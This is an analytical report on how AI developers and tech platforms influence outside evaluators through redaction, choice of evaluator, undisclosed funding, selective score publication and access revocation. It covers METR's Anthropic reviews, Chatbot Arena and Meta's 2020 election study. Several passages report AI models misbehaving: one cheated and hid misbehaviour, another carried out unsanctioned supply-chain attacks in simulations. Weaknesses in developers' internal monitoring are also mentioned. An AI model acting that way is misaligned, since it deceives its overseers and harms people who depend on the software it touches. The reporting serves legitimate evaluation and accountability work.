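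Because METR signed off on the text, Anthropic could not attribute to METR anything METR rejected. Only the final text is public, so readers cannot know whether Anthropic corrected a date or asked for a gentler verdict. METR also had less independent evidence to defend, because it based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR supplemented this material with its own tests, which it ran over ten business days.

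The Mythos 5.2 summary also appeared late. It contains METR's observations from 23 September, but METR did not publish it until 9 November. For nearly seven weeks, the public did not have METR's view that the model was a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The delay may have had an innocent explanation, since the summary was part of a system card. By the time it appeared, METR had released a much fuller assessment using far more internal information, and it told readers to consult that assessment for its broader view.

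### Two reviews, sixteen days apart

Anthropic had its strongest formal powers, including a veto, over the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October 2026, but it used them least there. The reviewers made only minor changes to wording, clarity and method in response to its comments. In METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, although its only stated power was redaction.

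The terms alone can't explain this. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The November assessment was much larger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. A rival could learn much more from that material than from a critique of a risk report. The pattern therefore fits Anthropic's explanation that it was protecting information useful to other developers.

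It would also fit a company that minds criticism of its arguments less than it minds outsiders examining its numbers. Two reviews are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that a right to redact can keep more from the public than an unused veto.

METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score, which METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

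But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. According to Bot Mutiny, the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A rate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress in one. METR chose between these estimates partly on evidence that readers can't see.

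METR's view on bottlenecks presents the same problem. The speed-up is much less alarming if a shortage of computing power or good ideas will soon limit it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. He thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public one, and he would accept the redactions if the report could not have been released without them.

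That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might read it differently from METR, in either direction. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As of 4 December, Anthropic had also declined to give the full version to a UK parliamentary committee, according to Byrne (2026) in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

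METR reduced the damage by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Readers of the GPT-5 report, by contrast, learned what was missing only because Sato answered a question on a forum.

### What Anthropic told the public about its own speed-up

Along with its November assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report Anthropic had released in August. The review draws on both the public and private versions of the report, so METR could compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally.

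In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

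The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but Anthropic did not say how easily the true figure could be above the threshold of 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate is 1.97 and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true figure would then be above 2 about 46 per cent of the time. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but hardly enough to make "not yet" a fair summary.

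The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a benchmark for judging how risky its models are. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. In its summary of that testing for the same card, METR warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

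This was a success for privileged access, because no one could have found the discrepancy from the public report alone, and Anthropic let METR describe it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, including the private wording and the figures behind the 1.97, which would have given it an easy excuse to remove embarrassing findings. But the correction came nearly three months after the original statement, while Anthropic's research was, by METR's estimate, moving at about twice its earlier speed.

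### How much suppression could this record reveal?

METR has reported no case in this series in which a developer blocked a report or made METR change a conclusion. It has also published unwelcome findings under every kind of agreement. OpenAI approved a report that its model cheated and hid misbehaviour. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that one of Anthropic's safety arguments was inadequate and that the company had miscounted its own survey. METR's *Updates* lists two more examples from 2026, when outside staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and, later, OpenAI's. METR published that it had found new weaknesses at both companies.

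Other evaluators have published unwelcome results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model beat every earlier model on three of SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio released the full report along with a summary, and included results for a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Apollo Research and Transluce have promised to disclose OpenAI's refusals, but their embedded work began only recently. The UK AI Security Institute negotiates as part of a government, so METR's experience is a poor guide to how developers treat the institute's drafts.

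These examples are fairly good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic don't routinely suppress findings. If they removed everything that made them look bad, METR could not have published much of this. METR's statements that reviewers didn't change its conclusions are also somewhat credible, because it has volunteered less flattering facts about holding back.

METR's reports are much weaker evidence about how a developer would treat a really damaging finding. Every report in the series that judged the overall risk from a particular model or group of models found it low or very low, or found that the model fell short of a dangerous level of ability. METR has often disputed a developer's reasoning, but it has not published a finding that a model was too dangerous to release. If all the models so far have been reasonably safe, this record would look the same whether a developer never blocks reports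 or blocks only those that reach that conclusion.

The record would also look the same if the second developer had already blocked such a report, because readers see only the evaluations that METR published. Redaction statements help only with published reports. For readers to learn about a blocked report, METR would need to be free to announce that it had started an evaluation and that the developer had blocked publication.

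## How can a developer shape the public record without editing a report?

Redactions and vetoes only matter once an evaluator has something to publish. A developer can also influence what the public learns by choosing who tests a model, paying for the test, or deciding which scores to announce. The developer may have a good reason for each of these choices, but readers often learn of the choices late or not at all.

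### Choosing the evaluator

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic supplied the model only to approved users, initially all American organisations, so the institute couldn't buy a subscription and test it after launch.

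Semafor wrote that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model, but two weeks later that decision looked less like a free choice. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic declined to comment on the request, though its launch announcement had said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. Anthropic also had reason to be careful, since Jones reports that the Trump administration had temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos over the summer.

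The request may not explain everything. The official described it as US policy for every new frontier model, yet the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may have shared Astra before the request arrived, or US officials may have finished with it sooner. Anthropic may also have been more cautious than necessary.

Whatever the reason, AISI had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but not to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 28 September, it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI couldn't run the same test on Mythos, and METR's short summary in Anthropic's system card was no substitute. Someone comparing the two models would have found an embarrassing government result for Astra and none for Mythos, even if the two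 models behaved identically.

The US government dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### Paying for the test without saying so

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of them, up from a previous best of 2.0 per cent, The Decoder reported. The same day, a new version of Epoch AI's paper thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint that one of Epoch AI's contractors posted on the forum LessWrong.

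The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI could see most of the problems and answers. That came out about a month later, when the complaint led Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, to apologise, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI was still finalising.
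- Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems themselves.
- Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. It asked before the November announcement, and OpenAI agreed shortly before announcing o3.

These terms gave Epoch AI more freedom to publish than OpenAI's 2025 contracts gave evaluators, since it didn't need OpenAI's approval for its findings. But during the benchmark's first weeks, Epoch AI couldn't tell readers who had paid for it. According to the LessWrong post, the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems still didn't know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI accepted some of the blame. Under the contract, it could have told all the contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them. Besiroglu added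 that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

None of this proves that o3's score was inflated. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, although only verbally, and had fully supported the holdout set. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

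Several commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a ban on training would not remove the advantage. A company that holds the answers can run dozens of versions of a model against the test and keep the design choices that raise the score. The test then no longer measures how the model does on unfamiliar questions, even though the company never trained on the problems. The commenters suspected that OpenAI could do this but had no evidence that it had. Readers in December still needed to know that it was possible, because OpenAI was using the score in its marketing.

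### Publishing only the best score

Researchers have studied a similar kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beats whom. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their contests:

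1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and an 11-point lead about 52 per cent.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants on the site at once under false names, and did not have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google tested 10. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

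Picking the best of many scores inflates the result because every measured score includes some luck. If a company tests *N* variants and publishes only the highest score, then on average

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

where β̂_k is the measured score of variant *k*. The effect appears even if the variants are identical. For example, if a company entered 27 copies of one model and luck moved each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best copy would on average score about 20 points above the model's true level.

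The researchers tested this on the live site with models from Cohere, where many of them work. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It estimated that private testing added around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

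The operators have the better case on the size of the effect, because the paper's simulation is hard to rely on. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the text gives about 50 points from 20. As the operators pointed out, the result also depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves.

The operators' response to the live experiment is weaker. They said the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between scores after seeing them benefits from this noise. New votes will eventually correct the inflated score, though it may already have appeared in the launch announcement.

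New votes also can't recover scores that nobody published. The operators said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, which they see as a protection against companies reporting only their highest score. The programmer Simon Willison replied on his blog that this misses the more interesting problem. He argued that if a vendor can test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished, the site is encouraging vendors to game it and withholding useful information about how well they are doing. Readers would judge one good score differently if they knew 26 others existed. A developer that quietly withdraws from a safety study keeps failures out of view in much the same way.

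Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of private variants each company can test at once, perhaps at three. The operators instead promised to label a company's score "provisional" if it had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes. The label would warn readers that a score might be inflated, but the private variants' scores would stay unpublished.

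Both sides had something at stake. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises, as the researchers disclosed, and the operators were defending their own leaderboard's reputation.

### Forbidding others to publish scores

A developer can also use contracts to control which scores are published. The best-known example comes from database companies such as Oracle, whose licences have long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. The usual defence is that outsiders may set up the software badly and publish a misleading figure. AI developers could make the same argument, since scores vary so much with the test setup.

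OpenAI's 2025 contracts require its approval to publish results from unreleased versions, which has a similar effect. OpenAI can publish its own results without anyone's approval, and it announced o3's FrontierMath score before customers could use o3. Until a model is on sale, the public may therefore see only the developer's figures and those it has allowed others to publish. If an outside test of an early version went badly and the developer withheld approval, the developer's own figure could be accurate but misleading.

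A ban on publishing benchmark results is narrower than a general confidentiality agreement, but it may hinder comparisons more. An evaluator might still be able to write that a model "performs well on security tasks", but without the score, no one can check whether a rival does better.

### Reporting results without names

The UK institute began by publishing scores without naming the developers. In May 2024, it reported tests of five models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). When testers asked harmful questions without trying to get around the safeguards, Green complied with up to 28 per cent of one set. The institute then tried simple attacks on every model except Yellow, and each of the four gave at least one harmful answer in five attempts at almost every question.

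The AI Safety Institute gave each developer detailed findings about its own model but identified the models to everyone else only by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers knew neither the models' names nor whether the institute had tested the latest versions. A hospital choosing a chatbot could not avoid Green because it did not know which model that was. Other researchers could not repeat the test on the same model, and no one outside could check whether Green's developer had fixed the problem or had been telling customers that its safeguards were strong.

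The arrangement benefited Green's developer, which received free, expert criticism of its product without having to answer for the result in public. It was less favorable to the other four developers, because readers couldn't rule them out as Green's developer.

One argument for using colours instead of the models' names is that telling the public which model is easiest to misuse also tells people who want to misuse it. The institute may also have wanted to avoid embarrassing developers, because it had existed for only about six months and depended on them to let it test unreleased models voluntarily. That would have been a reasonable choice for a new organisation, but it left the public without knowing which model was which. Commercial secrecy is a weaker explanation, because all five models were already in public use and the attacks needed only ordinary access.

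AISI continued to combine results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems. The report's stated aim is to show general trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". According to its summary, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of request, but neither model is named. A minister can learn from this whether safeguards are improving, but not which company is lagging. AISI no longer always withholds names, however. The headline of the 2026 result on GPT-6 Astra includes the model's name.

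Authors can also remove a name after publishing it. The abstract of the April 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that Meta tested 27 private variants. The abstract of that year's NeurIPS version attributes them to "one provider".

### Withdrawing access, or being able to

Of all these levers, revocation may have the largest effect for the least use. An evaluator who depends on a developer has to weigh each harsh sentence against future work. If the sentence is worth *b* to the evaluator, future access is worth *V*, and publishing would raise the chance of losing that access by *p*, a purely self-interested evaluator will cut the sentence whenever

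*pV* > *b*

If future access is worth 100 to the evaluator and the sentence is worth 3, the evaluator will cut the sentence once *p*, the chance that publishing it ends that access, exceeds 3 per cent. The developer need not know the sentence existed, because the decision depends on how the evaluator expects the company to react. One well-known case elsewhere can raise every evaluator's estimate of *p*. METR has admitted that relationships with companies affected how hard it contested redactions, which suggests that the calculation is not purely theoretical. But evaluators also care about honesty and their reputations, which raises *b*, the value they place on keeping the sentence.

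In the best-known case, which comes from social media, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University on 3 August 2021. The researchers ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook using a browser extension that volunteers installed. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, writing that the extension broke Facebook's rules against automated data collection and gathered information about users who had not agreed to it. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, and in October gave them 45 days to stop. It had also offered them its own data on advertising in the 2020 election, which they declined.

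In NYU Tandon's *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts*, the researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, replied that they collected identifying information only about advertisers. They believed Facebook was using privacy as a pretext to stop research it found inconvenient.

Clark had linked the decision to Facebook's privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later, the agency objected. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook had since acknowledged the order did not require its action. Levine hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims", but did not say whether it was. The researchers and their lawyers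 at the Knight First Amendment Institute called on Facebook to restore the accounts.

Facebook's year of warnings is good evidence that it did not invent the privacy complaint to stop a particular finding. It is harder to explain why Facebook waited until eight months after its own deadline to act. *Open Letter to Congress on NYU Researchers* (2021), by the advocacy group Accountable Tech, claims that the company acted hours after learning that the researchers were studying its role in the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. If so, Facebook could have sincerely objected to the extension and still have chosen that moment to act because of the research.

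The Ad Observatory was also less dependent on Facebook than an AI evaluator is on a developer, because it got its data from volunteers without the company's permission. Facebook could still shut its researchers out. It instead offered them data it had selected, at a time when it was also working with other academics on the 2020 election. Rep. Bill Foster complained at a hearing that researchers see only what companies want them to see and that access "can be cut off at any time", according to an article on his office's website. Edelson told the same hearing that tobacco companies don't get to decide who does research on smoking.

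In AI, the institute's loss of early access to Mythos 5.1 is a different kind of case, because the reason American officials gave was unrelated to the institute's findings, and the access was to a new model rather than one it was already studying. But it showed how quickly a well-funded government body could lose access it had come to rely on. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that testing would continue. When a reporter asked him whether the arrangement would last, he replied that anyone relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

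A developer that wanted to punish an AI evaluator would have little reason to act as publicly as Facebook did, because it could let an agreement expire, offer the next model to someone else, or grant access a week before launch instead of a month. These things also happen for ordinary reasons, so the evaluator may not know whether it is being punished. If it suspects retaliation, it could lose its remaining access by saying so, and its contract may forbid the accusation.

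Two weeks after the institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra, the UK government was still announcing that the institute would test OpenAI's models before release. This is weak evidence that developers don't always withdraw access after a report is published. But Narayan had reportedly lobbied Washington for that access, and a nonprofit with a few dozen staff has no minister to lobby on its behalf.

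## How independent was Meta's 2020 election research partnership?

When Facebook, soon to be renamed Meta, disabled the New York University researchers' accounts in August 2021, it was a year into a much larger study with academics who did have its permission. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study examined how the two platforms affected Americans' political attitudes and behaviour around that year's presidential election. On paper, the academics had better terms than most AI evaluators get. The company could not veto their findings, and they had final say over the text. The study is therefore a useful test of how much a right to publish helps researchers who depend on a company for nearly everything else.

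### How the partnership worked

The founders of Social Science One, which arranges research partnerships between companies and universities, recommended two academics to lead the outside team, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. These were Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud and Tucker recruited 15 others, mostly from Social Science One, and Meta had no veto over their choices.

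The researchers came from a narrow pool, though. Facebook had invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch the project and comment on it publicly. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said one could argue that members of Social Science One were "pre-vetted by Meta". He also said that some of the team were longtime critics of the company, so any vetting can't have been very strict.

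Meta paid to recruit participants, survey them and collect the data. The academics took no money from Meta, even for student assistants. This protected them from one conflict of interest but limited their access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. These academics refused, so they never had individual users' raw records on their own computers.

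The supplement to Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's later papers, describes how the work was divided. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys, and Meta recorded what people did on its platforms. Meta's researchers wrote the code that turned those records into tables, and the academics checked and approved it. The academics could view aggregated results or samples without names while a Meta employee shared a screen. Where privacy rules allowed, they could also repeat the analysis inside Meta's secure system.

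Both sides designed the studies, starting in March 2020, and registered their plans on 23 September, the day before the first feed experiments began. Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measurements and analysis in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop a disappointing result or choose a new measure after seeing the data. The plans stayed private until the papers came out. Meta reviewed the plans for legal, privacy and feasibility problems before anyone analysed the data.

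Each paper had a few "core authors", all academics, who had the final say in any disagreement about the plan or the text. Facebook (2020) announced that it could review papers before publication, but "not approve or reject" them, and could remove confidential or personally identifiable information. Allcott and colleagues describe a narrower right, under which Meta could only request changes to protect such information. Under either description, Meta's right did not cover findings it merely disliked. Social Science One published the operating contract, whereas no AI developer has published a complete agreement with an evaluator.

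The advertising study shows how these terms worked. The academics had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta considers minutes sensitive business information and released only each person's use relative to the sample average. A reader can see that someone used Facebook twice as much as average, but not whether that means one hour or four. Meta requested no changes when it reviewed the paper, because it had already withheld the figure. Readers know this only because the preregistered plan included minutes, so Allcott and colleagues had to explain why the paper didn't report them.

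### What the experiments found

Facebook had hoped the first papers would appear in mid-2021 at the earliest. *Science* and *Nature* published four of them in July 2023. Three reported experiments lasting about three months on consenting US adults.

The first study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced some people's usual feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. It sampled about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Neither their political knowledge nor their affective polarisation (dislike of people on the other political side) changed significantly.

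The second experiment removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news. The researchers found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

The third study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), covered 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, the platform pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share their politics. Such posts made up 53.7 per cent of what the control group saw and 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw. Posts from the other political side replaced only some of them, rising from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent.

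Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight registered measures of attitudes, and could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift that would move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the 55th percentile. But they warned that three months could not capture the effects of years on Facebook, and that showing people more like-minded content might polarise them even if showing them less did not make them less polarised.

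These results were convenient for Meta, because they suggested that altering the feed changed what people saw but not their views. That isn't a reason to doubt them, since academics controlled the papers and anyone can now compare the results with the registered plans.

### Wagner's "independence by permission"

Wagner observed 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours on the project and conducted 41 interviews. In his *Science* commentary, "Independence by Permission", he called the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical. But he concluded that the partnership should not be a model for others, because the academics were independent only to the extent that Meta allowed. Andrew Guess, who led the chronological-feed study, disagreed and called the project a "successful model for collaboration", as Princeton SPIA reported.

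Most of Wagner's evidence concerns events long before anyone drafted a paper. Some of the academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation or help people hold more accurate beliefs. Meta refused to let them test anything that would create new engineering work, so the experiments mostly removed or reordered what was already there. The results are therefore limited as evidence about Facebook's options. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed was never a realistic alternative, because much of what Facebook shows people only makes sense if something ranks it. A null result for that feed doesn't show whether a better-designed one would have worked.

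Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says one could read this as an attempt to ensure that the "big splash" came from a finding that Facebook did little harm. The order also had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to it, but they could have started with a broad study of how information moved through Facebook. That study's lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper for a tenure case.

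Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Wagner saw one episode that fits this description. The lead researchers on one *Science* paper had asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom and been refused. After the journal accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they had not had network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used some, and explained that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data.

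Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He saw no such reticence about methods, on which Meta's researchers readily offered suggestions. But the episode shows why the right to ask for data may not be enough. The academics had to know which kinds of data existed to ask for the right one, and the people who knew worked for Meta.

The academics also relied on Meta's definitions. Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook classifier to decide whether each person was liberal or conservative, and therefore which posts counted as like-minded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings hard for others to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues did compare the classifier's scores with what people said about their own politics, which answers part of this objection. Their supplement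 also contained a minor error that is harder to guard against, because it came from describing data that somebody else had collected and labelled. An *Author Correction* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) removed a variable described as counting violations of Facebook's policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior". The policy did not apply to individual pieces of content, so the variable could not have measured that.

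### The feed that changed during the experiment

The most serious scientific dispute concerns Guess and colleagues' study of the chronological feed. After the November 2020 election, Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues count 63 such "break-glass" changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). The control group's feed used that algorithm, so the baseline for the comparison changed partway through the experiment. Guess and colleagues did not report this in their paper.

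Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset and found that the share of news link views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the 40.9 per cent difference.

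Some rough arithmetic shows how much. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, which puts the algorithmic feed at 59.1. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been

59.1 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 78

and the algorithm's advantage would shrink from 40.9 to about 22 per cent. But the drop began about 40 days into a 91-day experiment. If it affected only the remaining 51 days, the figure without the changes would have been about 68, an advantage of 32 per cent. On these numbers, Facebook's ordinary algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but the published comparison made it look better than it normally was.

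This calculation depends on the accuracy of the 24 per cent figure, which Bagchi and colleagues treat with caution. They classified news outlets by their ratings for factual reporting, whereas Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts with repeated misinformation reports. The dates don't match exactly either. Election misinformation may also have surged after the vote, in which case the changes had a larger effect than the drop suggests.

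It is harder to say what this means for the better-known finding that the chronological feed did not affect polarisation. The emergency changes probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups, which should have made any harm from such content easier to detect, yet the groups' attitudes still did not differ significantly. But people who blame Facebook for polarisation usually mean its ordinary algorithm. If that algorithm inflames people and the emergency version does not, an experiment that ran partly on the emergency version could miss the harm. This is less of a problem for the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups kept an algorithmic feed and the changes presumably reached both.

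*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 alongside an editorial, "Context matters in social media". Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* carries the Wall Street Journal's account. *Science*'s editor, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, but he wanted the paper's readers to know about the concerns, especially with another election approaching. The journal published a correction to the paper that December, listed under Guess (2024), though it may not have been related to this dispute.

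Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. In response to the criticism, Meta and its research partners said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. That seems to be true, but it doesn't address the objection, which was about the comparison. Meta also said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study. If so, the academics could have mentioned the emergency changes, and Meta had no right to stop them from publishing their conclusions. Yet according to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the changes. If Meta was transparent with the researchers, the omission looks more like poor disclosure by the whole team than suppression by Meta.

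How much the academics could have done about the changes depends on how much detail they had. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. There is no good evidence that Meta made them to influence the study, and the aftermath of the election gave it an obvious reason to act. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows researchers are studying it could alter its algorithm to improve the results. Preregistration does not prevent this, because it commits only the researchers to a plan and the company can still change its platform. Similarly, AI evaluators need reliable version labels because a developer could change a model during an evaluation.

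Even this criticism depended on Meta's data. Bagchi and colleagues had a data-sharing agreement with the company, although Meta did not fund, oversee or review their work. They report that Facebook has not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to check a similar study of the 2024 election.

### Who told the public what the results meant

Meta's president of global affairs published *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) on the day the first papers appeared. He wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation or meaningfully affect political attitudes. He conceded that the questions were "not fully settled", and stressed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

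Some of the researchers objected to Meta's account of the findings, and so did *Science*. Wagner agreed with the journal. He told Hendrix that Clegg's claims went beyond both the papers and the wider research, and that hardly any serious scholar had argued that social media alone caused polarisation. The word "alone" made Clegg's first claim easy to defend. His second claim, that the features have no meaningful effect, needs much more evidence than three months of altered feeds during an unusually heated election. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* argued instead that the new studies were not substantial enough to outweigh evidence from inside Meta.

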